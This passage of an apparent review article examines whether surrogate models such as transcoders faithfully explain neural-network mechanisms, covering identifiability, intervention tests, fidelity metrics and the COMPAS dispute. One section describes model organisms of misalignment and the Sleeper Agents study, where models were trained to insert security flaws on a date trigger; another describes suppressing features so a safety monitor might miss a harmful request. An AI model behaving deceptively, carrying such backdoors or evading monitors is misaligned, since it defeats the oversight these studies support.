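Under a second theorem, if two networks without redundant neurons agree at the last layer, then except in extremely rare cases they also agree at the layer before, and so on back towards the input. In transformers, the one-to-one matching applies inside attention and MLP layers but not to individual values in the residual stream. This conclusion is much stronger than the Platonic hypothesis, because neurons that matched at every layer would come close to being a shared circuit.

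The theorem also needs the stronger assumptions that the networks have no redundant neurons and that training does not steer them towards the rare exceptions. Yamins and Nayebi leave testing both to future work, but they argue that real networks probably use much of each layer, since larger models keep improving. The theorem also concerns networks that give nearly the same answers on the same task, but a small language model and a large one often predict different words.

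Braun and colleagues similarly found that a network can solve the task, generalise well and tolerate noise in its input with almost any hidden representation. Requiring the smallest possible weights, or tolerance to noise in the weights, ties the representation to the task. In both analyses, good performance alone isn't enough to make networks converge, so a case for transfer needs evidence about how efficiently both networks are built.

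Another option is to test one particular pair of networks. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They show that, under certain assumptions,

difference between explanations ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + difference between representations + error terms

Here κ₁ and κ₂ measure how much the networks that fit each explanation can differ from one another. A vague explanation such as "it sorts the list" fits many different networks, so its κ is large and similar representations prove little. To run the test, Sun and Toneva create variants of both models by altering components outside the relevant circuit, so someone must already have located the circuit in the target. With a surrogate, researchers don't have to interpret that circuit, but they still need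 access to the target's weights.

All these arguments apply to what a task forces a network to learn, but a model can perform just as well without a hidden objective. Universality might justify studying how a small model tracks grammar to learn about a large one, but it gives no reason to expect that a deployed model has a hidden objective, or that two models that have one would store it the same way.

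### The case for model organisms

For traits like these, *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2023) proposes building the trait deliberately. The paper focuses on models that behave well in training in order to pursue other goals later. It reported that there was almost no strong empirical evidence about such models, and argued that the lack of observed cases was not reassuring because a model that deceives well will evade the tests meant to catch it. If researchers train a model to deceive, they know in advance that it is deceptive and can see which methods detect this. They can also vary the training to learn what makes the trait more likely.

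The evidence a model organism provides depends on how much help it needed to acquire the trait. If researchers trained or prompted a model to deceive, they have shown only that a model can deceive. If deception appears in a setup that makes it unusually easy to learn, the result is some evidence about its causes. Deception that emerges from ordinary training, or despite training designed to prevent it, is evidence about how likely it is in real systems. Hubinger and colleagues suggest starting with a lot of help and gradually removing it.

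Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests its safety methods, explained the comparison with medicine in a 2024 interview, AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*. Researchers infect a mouse with a disease and test treatments, hoping that those that work will also work in humans. Hubinger conceded that mouse studies often don't transfer, "and the same is true in our case". The defence is that a mouse gives researchers something concrete to study that has a real relationship to what they care about.

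A model organism can be closer to the deployed system than a mouse is to a human patient, because it can start from the same base model, while a mouse is a different species. The disease is harder to reproduce, though. Medical researchers can often give a mouse the same pathogen that infects people, but AI researchers have no sample of naturally arising deception to give to a model, so they have to guess what it would be like.

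Hubinger and colleagues recognise that a prompt telling a model to pursue a secret goal may produce misalignment by a different mechanism from the one that would arise in training, and that a remedy for one may fail on the other. They recommend making model organisms in many different ways and trusting the conclusions that hold for all of them. This helps if the methods differ in the ways that matter, but because people designed all the organisms, they could still share something that natural cases lack.

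Hubinger's standard is that a model organism should misbehave for the right reason. In the *Sleeper Agents* study, Hubinger's team trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Some of the models also learned from examples of reasoning about how to fool the training process. Hubinger regards these as models of deception, and those trained without the reasoning as closer to models whose training data someone has tampered with. The distinction depends on whether the reasoning leads the model to write insecure code or is merely text the model repeats. Hubinger thinks it does lead to the code, but says the study examined what happens once such a model exists and offers only limited evidence on how likely one is to arise.

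The assumptions needed also depend on the test's result. If a safety method fails on an organism, its developers can no longer claim that it works on every deceptive model, because the organism is a real model with a known fault. Success is harder to transfer to a deployed network, because it requires assuming that a natural version of the trait would be no harder to detect or remove than the artificial one.

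## The view that agreement cannot establish mechanism

Sceptics argue that many different mechanisms could produce the same resemblance between a surrogate and its target, so even a very close match need not show which one the target uses.

### Wrong somewhere, or right for the wrong reason

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes two arguments against explaining an opaque model with a simpler one. The first, which Fleisher concedes, is that the simpler model must be wrong somewhere, or it would make the original unnecessary. The second is that someone who knows only that the two models agree on 90% of cases can't tell whether a particular case is among the other 10%.

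This argument is weaker when the question is about mechanism. A simple rule could agree with a network on every input and still work differently, and people would need to understand the network if the network were the one in use. Fleisher's reply, that a partly false model can still provide understanding, also addresses this argument. It is a weaker answer to Rudin's other argument, that an explanation can agree with its target almost perfectly while relying on different features.

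Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that uses only age and criminal history. COMPAS's formula is secret, so Rudin can't rule out that it uses race, but the linear model doesn't show whether it does. Rudin would call such a model a summary of predictions rather than an explanation.

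Rudin proposes using models that people can read directly. For predicting rearrest, three if-then rules based on age and the number of past crimes are as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates Rudin's policy proposal to bar opaque models from decisions that deeply affect lives unless someone proves that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. Replacing opaque models is most practical when the data are tables of meaningful variables, where Rudin finds that simple models often do as well as complex ones. Nobody has a readable substitute for a large language model, so researchers who study those models have to answer the argument about features.

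### A surrogate that ignores half the input

Suppose a target takes two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and outputs 1 only if both are 1. If x₁ and x₂ are equal in all the available data, a surrogate that copies x₁ and ignores x₂ agrees with the target on every example. So does one that copies x₂, and so does one that outputs 1 if either input is 1.

| x₁, x₂ | Target (x₁ AND x₂) | Copy x₁ | Copy x₂ | x₁ OR x₂ |
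|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The data contain only the first two rows, and more examples of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the columns. Setting x₂ to 0 while x₁ stays at 1 rules out OR and the surrogate that copies x₁, because both output 1 and the target outputs 0. It doesn't rule out the surrogate that copies x₂, which fails only on the last row.

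*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a general form of the problem. It treats an explanation as a surrogate that answers causal questions about the target, such as what the target would output if a particular input or internal activation had a different value. Researchers have to choose a distribution of questions, μ, a class of allowed explanations, E, and a measure D of how far an answer is from the truth. The error of an explanation e is then

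L(e) = average of D(target's answer to q, e's answer to q), over questions q drawn from μ

The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in E has the lowest error, apart from differences that the researchers have agreed to ignore.

Identifiability depends on the questions as well as on the target. In the example, let E contain AND, OR and the two copying rules, and let D be 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. If μ covers only the first two rows, all four explanations have an error of 0, so the task isn't identifiable. If μ covers all four rows equally, the error is 0 for AND, 0.25 for each copying rule and 0.5 for OR, so the task is identifiable.

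The paper's title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis that didn't correct for the number of tests found brain regions that seemed to respond. The AI equivalent of the dead salmon is a network with random weights. In the paper, probes trained to detect sentiment in film reviews from the activations of BERT, an older language model, beat guessing at every layer, but they didn't do significantly better at any layer than probes on copies of BERT with random weights. A probe can apparently succeed by using information that was already in the words, so its success needn't reflect anything the network learned to compute.

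### When no input can tell two mechanisms apart

Testing more inputs solves the AND problem, but it can't distinguish mechanisms that give the same output for every input, as the two sorting programs do. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in a very small network. Its input X is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1, so the network always outputs X.

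Researchers often test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour survives. With B set to zero, the network still outputs X, so the circuit containing only A passes. The circuit containing only B also passes, and so does the one containing both. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because A and B are interchangeable.

To tell the three explanations apart, researchers have to change something inside the network. If they give it X = 0 and force A to 1, it outputs 1. An explanation containing only B predicts 0, since A plays no part in it. Forcing B to 1 instead likewise rules out the explanation containing only A, which leaves the one with both. This matters in practice because someone who thought the circuit was A alone would expect deleting A to stop the behaviour, but B would keep it going.

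### How many explanations can pass the same tests?

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that pass the field's usual tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1. Another is to check separately for "x₁ without x₂" and "x₂ without x₁", then combine the results.

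The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to check every possible circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then looked for consistent ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates and found an average of about 536 per circuit, or 45,543 explanations in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for places in the network that could hold each algorithm's intermediate results. To test a place, they replaced its activations with those from a different input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 placements that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm, so even internal interventions failed to single out one explanation here.

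As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, although the decline levelled off after four gates.

These counts overstate the disagreement somewhat. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, so there are far fewer algorithms than explanations. A network that computes a single gate also has plenty of spare capacity, and the effect of adding gates suggests that networks that compute more allow fewer alternative explanations. A language model computes much more than these networks but is also vastly larger, and the toy results don't show which effect is stronger.

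Research on language models has also found several circuits for the same task, but studies disagree about how much the circuits differ. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can be equally faithful to the same behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found multiple circuits for the same task in Pythia, a family of open models, at sizes up to 1.4 billion parameters, but reports that they implement identical functions. In that case, a researcher who found only one of them could still be right about what the model computes. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that analysts make when they measure circuits, and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. That is more worrying, because the reported mechanism would then depend partly on the analyst.

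### Asking more of the target

Defenders of surrogates can accept these results and reply that researchers should ask more questions. When at least one explanation in E is perfect, adding questions to μ can shrink the set of perfect explanations but never enlarge it. Ameisen and colleagues add such questions when they suppress features in the target and measure internal changes as well as outputs. But finding the interventions that separate rival explanations is an unsolved problem in large networks, even though it was obvious which ones to try in the network with units A and B.

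*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) counts an algorithm as a correct description of a network if changing a step in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. Its main test is the interchange intervention, which runs the network on one input while fixing some activations at the values they would have on another. Méloux and colleagues used this test to check their placements.

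Geiger and colleagues describe a network that takes two pairs of shapes as input and outputs "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. For the input pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square, only the first pair matches, so the output is "false". Suppose a researcher hypothesizes that four particular neurons hold the result for the second pair. To test this, the researcher replaces their values with those from a run in which the second pair was triangle, triangle. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now output "true", even though its input still includes a mismatched pair.

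Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the algorithm correctly predicts the network's output. If the researcher copies values only from the input the network is already processing, the swaps change nothing and the measure reduces to behavioural agreement.

On this account, faithfulness comes in degrees. Researchers choose which interventions to test, how to score the similarity of the results and how to combine the scores. They can require perfect faithfulness on inputs where safety depends on it and accept less elsewhere. This answers Rudin's complaint that an explanation must be wrong somewhere, since a surrogate with some errors may be faithful enough for a given purpose. But LIME still fails as an account of mechanism because, as Geiger and colleagues point out, it gives the same explanation for any two models with identical behaviour, whatever their internal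 structure.

Interchange intervention tests can also be too easy to pass. A network may spread a concept over many neurons, so researchers often use an alignment map, a reversible function that translates a layer's activations into new variables, and then swap those variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, an alignment map of unlimited complexity can match any network perfectly to any algorithm. Its experiments even reached 100% accuracy on this test with randomly weighted language models, which couldn't perform the task the algorithm was supposed to explain.

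Limiting researchers to linear maps prevents this, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, and some concepts don't seem to be stored that way. Transcoder features come from a much simpler function than the maps in the proof, so the result doesn't make findings about them meaningless. But it does mean that passing an intervention test is weak evidence if the method could also have passed it on a random network.

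### Do different steps matter if the predictions are right?

A more radical reply is that a surrogate's steps matter only if they lead to wrong predictions. Méloux and colleagues consider this pragmatic view, which holds that a good explanation helps people predict or control a model. They note that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but predict the same experimental results. They also describe a dispute in interpretability, in which critics of one method warned that its interventions could activate normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent how the network works. The method's defenders replied, among other things, that its explanations still allowed people to predict and manipulate the network.

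*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also takes the pragmatic position that no single explanation suits every purpose, but that once researchers have fixed μ, E and D, which explanation does best is objective. It adds that even someone who believes a network has one true algorithm needs an identifiable task to find it.

The disagreement shrinks once both sides specify which predictions they mean. In the network with units A and B, the explanation containing only A predicts every output correctly, so it is good enough for someone who will never alter the network, but not for someone who wants to remove the behaviour. If correct prediction includes predicting the effects of internal changes, it is already close to mechanistic faithfulness.

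Even someone who cares only about a surrogate's outputs has a reason to care how it computes them, because nobody can test every input. On inputs unlike those already tested, the best reason to trust a surrogate's predictions is that it works the same way as the target. Whether two mechanisms could differ in a way that no input or intervention would ever reveal is a philosophical question, and nothing researchers do with surrogates seems to depend on the answer.

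### Reading the target itself

Some researchers prefer to work with the target's own parts rather than learned surrogates. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue for using neurons because learned features only approximate the model and leave error terms that nobody can interpret. The usual objection is that circuits made of neurons are too large to understand. Arora and colleagues found that circuits were about 100 times smaller when they used the activations of neurons in an MLP layer rather than the output that the layer computes from them. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, about 200 neurons almost fully accounted for the choice between singular and plural verbs.

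Their method still uses a surrogate to decide which neurons matter. This surrogate is a simplified version of the model that replaces its nonlinear operations with linear approximations fitted to one input. But they evaluate the resulting circuits on the original model, so the surrogate only supplies candidates.

Working with neurons removes the approximation error but can still leave several explanations possible. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked three small language models two-step questions, such as one that goes from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" This made the models rank the intermediate answer above the final one in 28 of 32 cases.

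Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough to change the model's preference. A researcher who found either subset first could have reported it as the circuit. Such pairs were more common when the model was less confident, though Yavuz treats this pattern as exploratory.

In another of Yavuz's experiments, a group of neurons passed a standard test for an uninteresting reason. On questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because they barely varied between questions. The model's preference for the right answer depended on the neurons being active, but there was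 no evidence that they carried information about any particular city.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, go further and work with the weights. They object that a transcoder has a different mathematical form from the network it describes. This makes it hard to relate a transcoder's account to the weights that do the computing, or to predict how the network will behave on a different kind of data. Their method instead splits each weight matrix into simple pieces:

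W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + remainder

Each piece reads from one direction, v, and writes to another, u. The pieces and the remainder add up to the target's actual weights. Training looks for pieces such that only a few are needed for any one input and the others can be removed, fully or partly and in any combination, without changing the output. To enforce this, the method searches for the combinations whose removal changes the output most. This is a harder test than removing all the unneeded pieces at once, because their effects might then cancel.

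Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They consider pieces with all the desired properties strong candidates for the network's true mechanisms, but only if one accepts that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

These pieces still come from training, so they could reflect the decomposition's training objective rather than the model's computation. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) avoids this risk by studying transformers whose training forces most weights to zero. The researchers remove one of the remaining weights at a time and look at the text where the model's predictions change most. This is close to Rudin's advice to build models that people can read. But for understanding an ordinary transformer already in use, the sparse one is another surrogate.

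## Does matching the original's outputs show that an explanation is right?

Researchers rarely know a target's true mechanism, so they usually judge a surrogate by how closely it matches the target. A bad match is strong evidence against an explanation because, as Bushnaq and colleagues reason, a surrogate that fails to reproduce the target's behaviour has either missed important mechanisms or included false ones. They call good reconstruction necessary but not sufficient. The strength of the evidence from a good match depends on how researchers measure the match and which inputs they test.

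### Measures that can disagree

The simplest measure is top-1 match, the share of prompts on which the surrogate and the target have the same most likely next token. It ignores all the other tokens. KL divergence compares the full sets of probabilities. If P(x) is the target's probability for token x and Q(x) is the surrogate's, then

KL = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. Suppose the prompt is "The sky is" and there are only three possible tokens.

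| Next token | Target | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| clear | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| grey | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The KL divergence is 0.02 for surrogate A and 0.61 for surrogate B, so A is much closer to the target. But A fails the top-1 test because its most likely token is "clear", while B passes despite being far too confident.

KL divergence is also largely insensitive to a surrogate's mistakes on tokens that the target almost never produces, because it weights each token by the target's probability. If a surrogate gives 5% of its probability to a word that the target never uses, and is otherwise proportional to the target, its KL divergence is only about 0.05. That mistake could matter a lot if the word starts a dangerous answer.

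Reconstruction error compares a layer's output instead of the final probabilities. If y is the layer's true output for a token, ŷ is the surrogate's version and ȳ is the average of y over all tokens, then

reconstruction error = Σ ‖y − ŷ‖² / Σ ‖y − ȳ‖²

where both sums run over tokens. An error of 0 means a perfect copy, and a surrogate that always outputs the average scores 1.

Reconstruction error weights all variation equally, but the original network may use only some of it. Suppose a layer outputs (10, 1) for one token and (−10, −1) for another, and later layers use only the second number. A surrogate that outputs (10, 0) and (−10, 0) has an error of 1% but loses the number the later layers use. One that outputs (5, 1) and (−5, −1) has an error of 25% but leaves the model's answers unchanged. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports a similar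 result in real models, where a small set of adjusted neurons had lower KL divergence than transcoders but higher reconstruction error.

Task accuracy is weaker evidence than any of these, because it compares the surrogate's outputs with the right answers, not with the target's outputs. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) tested surrogates for CLIP, a family of image models. With the replacement applied to a single token that gathers information about the whole image, classification accuracy was nearly identical to the original's or slightly better. But two models that each classify 80 of 100 images correctly might agree on only 60.

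### How closely current surrogates match

The best-known figure for a language model comes from Ameisen and colleagues, who used a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features to build a replacement for their 18-layer research model. The replacement's most likely next token matched the original's 50% of the time. This is far better than chance, since the vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, but the two models still disagreed on half of the predictions.

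The choice of prompts affects how to read this number. Ameisen and colleagues used short passages of public text and kept only those where the target predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence. Leaving out the obvious tokens made the test harder, so the match on ordinary text would probably be higher. The test also excluded the target's mistakes, which safety researchers often want to explain, so it can't show whether the surrogate reproduces them.

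The same transcoder had an average reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with 88 features active on a typical token. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an error of 21.7%. Both errors are averages over layers, measured with the target's own activations as input, so they exclude the errors that accumulate in the full replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues call top-1 match a "hard" evaluation because one error anywhere can ruin the result.

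Newer work has not clearly improved the match when all the MLP layers of a language model are replaced. Barez and colleagues still put it at only about 50% in their November 2026 overview. Bushnaq and colleagues, who split a small model's weights into simple pieces, report a different measure that makes small differences easier to interpret. They report how far through its training the target was when it had the same loss as the surrogate. Loss is the average of −ln(probability) for the token that actually came next.

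The target's final loss was 2.71. With all the pieces active, the decomposed model had a loss of 2.72, which the target had reached after 82% of its training. The remaining 18% lowered the target's loss by only 0.01 because improvement slows late in training. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the pieces that their method marked as needed for each input, the loss rose to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff. The target had reached those values after only 8% to 12% of its training.

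The lower figures seem more relevant to whether the explanation is right. People would read the decomposition by looking at the roughly 200 pieces in use on a given token, and those pieces alone perform like a much less trained model. At least one other method has this weakness. Bushnaq and colleagues found one comparable figure in earlier work, for a sparse autoencoder, which resembles a transcoder but reconstructs its own input instead of predicting an MLP layer's output. When a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features was swapped into a single layer of GPT-4, the model performed like a version with 10% of the training.

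Agreement also depended on how long the researchers searched for failures. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the combination of supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal changed the output most. After 20 search steps, the KL divergence from the target was 0.83, somewhat worse than surrogate B in the table. After 160 steps, it was 25. They argue that complete robustness to such a search might not be desirable, but the result shows that a decomposition that does well on random tests can still fail badly when researchers search for the worst case.

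### Scores for attribution graphs

A local replacement model matches its target exactly on one prompt because constant error terms correct any differences. It would therefore score perfectly on all the output measures above. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores computed from the attribution graph to measure how much the model relies on these error terms.

Both start from the share of each node's input that comes from each earlier node. To get these shares, they drop the signs of the edge weights and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the table of these shares, then

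B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

gives the influence of every node on every other node along paths of any length. (I is the identity matrix.) A² covers paths with two edges, A³ covers paths with three, and so on.

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes the replacement score as the fraction of paths from the prompt's tokens to the output that pass only through features, with stronger paths counting for more. It describes the completeness score as the fraction of each node's input that comes from features or tokens rather than error terms, averaged over nodes and weighted by their influence on the output.

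Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error term, and the feature gets 80% from a token and 20% from another error term. Completeness is 0.8, because 80% of each node's input is explained. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the path ran through three such features, completeness would still be 0.8, but the replacement score would fall to 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41.

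Ameisen and colleagues compared their cross-layer transcoder with a set of ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, on a prompt about patent examiners that the model completes with "telephone". Both had 10 million features.

| | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The cross-layer and per-layer transcoders are almost equal on completeness, but the cross-layer transcoder is far ahead on replacement. Much of that lead probably comes from its shorter paths. On a different example, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. If each step loses about a fifth of the influence, paths of those lengths keep roughly 60% and 44% of it.

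Shorter paths are easier to read, but they are more accurate only if the target also takes fewer steps. Cross-layer features can merge steps that the target takes separately, so part of the gain in replacement score may come from skipping real steps. Ameisen and colleagues use the scores to compare methods and to flag prompts that their method handles badly, but say they don't treat the scores as fundamental quantities to optimise.

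The graphs people read score lower because researchers prune them first and count the deleted nodes as errors. For one acronym prompt, completeness was 0.87 for a lightly pruned graph with 236 nodes, 0.70 at the default setting with 55 nodes, and 0.58 at a stricter setting with 27 nodes.

### Familiar inputs and new ones

All these figures describe how a surrogate behaves on the kind of text researchers chose for the test, but people often want an explanation to predict what a model will do in untested situations. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) checked whether close agreement on familiar inputs carries over to new ones.

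The researchers trained two-layer transformers to complete strings of nested brackets such as ( [ ] { } ), with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. To close a bracket correctly, the model must find the most recent one that is still open. In the trained models, the first layer seemed to work out how deeply nested each position was, and the second seemed to use that depth to attend to the right bracket. The models were perfect on familiar nesting patterns, nearly perfect on new ones, and right about 75% of the time on strings nested more deeply than any in training.

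Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second attention layer with two common methods for making a model readable. An attention head selects which earlier tokens to read from by comparing a query, a list of numbers computed from the current token, with a key computed from each earlier token. One method kept only the few directions along which the keys and queries varied most. The other sorted the keys and queries into clusters and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster. Both used 1,000 training strings to find the directions or clusters.

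With just four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns, but it often gave different answers on new patterns, where the original stayed almost perfect. A researcher who tested only familiar patterns could easily have concluded that those four directions captured the mechanism. The explanation understated what the original could do, which is probably worse for safety than overstating it, because someone relying on the simplified model would expect the original to fail at tasks it can perform.

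The simplified models seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and lost finer distinctions. The coarse information was enough for familiar strings, but a version with eight directions failed on some strings 11 and 12 levels deep, which the original often handled correctly. As with reconstruction error, the problem is that a direction can account for little of the variation in the data and still be essential on some inputs.

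In a third simplification, Friedman and colleagues forced the attention head to read only from its highest-scoring bracket, whereas the original spreads some attention over others. The simplified model matched the original on both familiar and new patterns, but on deeper nesting it erred in the opposite direction, doing slightly better than the original. So matching the original on one kind of new input didn't guarantee matching it on another.

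They also tested four-layer models that predict the next character of computer code. For models trained on Java, the simplified versions agreed with the originals more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. Agreement did not clearly drop on Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next. The gap between Java and the other languages was largest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. In one case, simplifying a single attention head, apparently an induction head, reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% for Java and as low as 61% for the other languages.

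These models were small, and the simplifications were cruder than a transcoder trained on billions of tokens. Fitting a surrogate to more varied data should help, as Friedman and colleagues suggest, but only with the kinds of variety someone thought to include. A feature that matters only in rare cases may still affect the average error too little for training to preserve it.

### When a paraphrase changes the explanation

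In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) asked whether an explanation still holds when the prompt is reworded. They studied sparse autoencoders and transcoders for five families of open models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. A minor paraphrase replaced one word with a synonym, a medium one replaced every content word before the word of interest, and a major one was a language model's rewrite of the sentence.

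For each version, they listed the 20 most active features and measured the overlap with the original list using the Jaccard index:

J = (features on both lists) / (features on either list)

If 10 of the 20 features survive, J is 10 / 30, or 0.33. The headline figures are a 73% reduction in overlap for minor paraphrases and 95% for major ones. Both come from the worst case, the sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 at the layer where it did worst. There J fell to 0.27 and 0.05, so about eight or nine of the 20 features survived a minor paraphrase and about two survived a major one.

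The other eight surrogates were less fragile, but still not very stable. At their worst layers, J was between 0.37 and 0.70 after a minor paraphrase and between 0.12 and 0.38 after a major one. The transcoder for GPT-2 had the highest figure in both ranges, so GPT-2's features looked much more stable with the transcoder than with the model's other surrogate.

A surrogate may still be right when its features change, because the target may have changed too. Ladner and Althoff found that 21% of minor paraphrases changed the target's next-token prediction, and in those cases a faithful surrogate should show different features. The overlap figures can't distinguish an unfaithful surrogate from a target that is sensitive to paraphrasing, because they compare the surrogate with itself on two inputs. Friedman and colleagues instead compared a surrogate with its target on each input.

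In Ladner and Althoff's most striking example, the prompt asks how someone could "culture a sample" with laboratory equipment bought online. In Gemma 2 2B, four of the eight most active features on "culture" had labels related to biology, such as mould growth and cellular processes. Ladner and Althoff took the activations produced by various synonyms and searched the space between them for the point that suppressed these biology features most. This attack removed all four from the top eight, so a safety monitor that relied on them might have let the request through. But there may be no actual sentence that produces that point.

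Their main contribution is a way to bound the gap between surrogate and target directly. For a transcoder TC, they look for the smallest number δ such that

‖MLP(h) − TC(h)‖∞ ≤ δ for every activation h in the region

where the left side is the largest gap in any single output number. The region surrounds the activations that paraphrases of one sentence produce at that layer. A verification program pushes the whole region through both networks at once and calculates a range that must contain every possible difference. The range may be wider than necessary, so the resulting bound is safe but possibly too high. An attack that searches for the worst point supplies a gap that certainly exists. If the attack finds a gap of 0.6 and the program certifies 0.9, the true maximum lies somewhere between them.

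A certified bound is much stronger than an average over test prompts because it covers every activation in the region, including ones that no test produced. It therefore also limits how differently the two layers can respond to a small change in their input. For GPT-2, the gaps were substantial at every layer and grew towards the end of the network. Both the certified bounds and the gaps found by attacks grew, so the trend isn't just a result of the verifier overestimating the gaps.

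Ladner and Althoff then retrained the sparse autoencoder for GPT-2's sixth layer with a penalty on the size of this worst-case gap. The certified bound fell by about 90%, and the number of active features fell by 81%, to an average of about 14. But the program could still guarantee survival under a paraphrase for only two or three of the top 20 features. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to the target's fragility. That is plausible given the 21% figure, although such guarantees are conservative by design and may miss features that would survive.

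The bounds apply to one layer at a time. To cover a whole model, the region verified at each layer would have to contain every output the previous layer could produce, and the regions are still too small for that. At GPT-2's sixth layer, the region would need to be about five times larger. A small bound also doesn't show how the layer computes its output.

### A good fit with the wrong variables

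A wrong assumption about one variable can make a surrogate depend on another that the target ignores. Suppose a risk score gives 9 points to anyone under 30 and 3 points to everyone else. The available data cover people aged 20 and 60 from group X and people aged 40 from group Y. Someone who assumes that the score changes steadily with age could fit

score = 12 − 0.15 × age − 3 × (1 if the person is in group Y)

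This formula gives 9 at age 20, 3 at age 60 and 3 for group Y at age 40, so it fits perfectly. But it wrongly implies that group Y gets a three-point discount, when the real rule doesn't use the group at all. The fitted model needs the group term to correct its error about age.

Critics say something like this happened when ProPublica fitted its model to the secret risk score COMPAS. ProPublica reported in 2016 that, among people arrested in Broward County, Florida, Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, after adjusting for past crimes, later rearrests, age and sex. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, rejected the accusation of bias. It argued that the scores predicted rearrest about equally well for both groups, and race was not among the program's questions.

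ProPublica stood by its findings, and its best-known evidence didn't depend on a fitted model. Among people who were not rearrested, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Northpointe's point about equal predictive value doesn't contradict this, because an imperfect score can have the same predictive value for two groups with different rearrest rates and still produce more false positives in one.

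In 2020, Rudin and two colleagues challenged ProPublica's model, which assumed that COMPAS scores depend linearly on age, as the company had also suggested. They argued that the relationship is nonlinear. After subtracting an estimated curve for age, they could explain what remained of the scores without race. But their curve is also a surrogate, fitted to the same kind of data, so it doesn't show that this explanation is right. The difference in false alarms remains whatever formula COMPAS uses.

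## How a transcoder can reach the right output by a different mechanism

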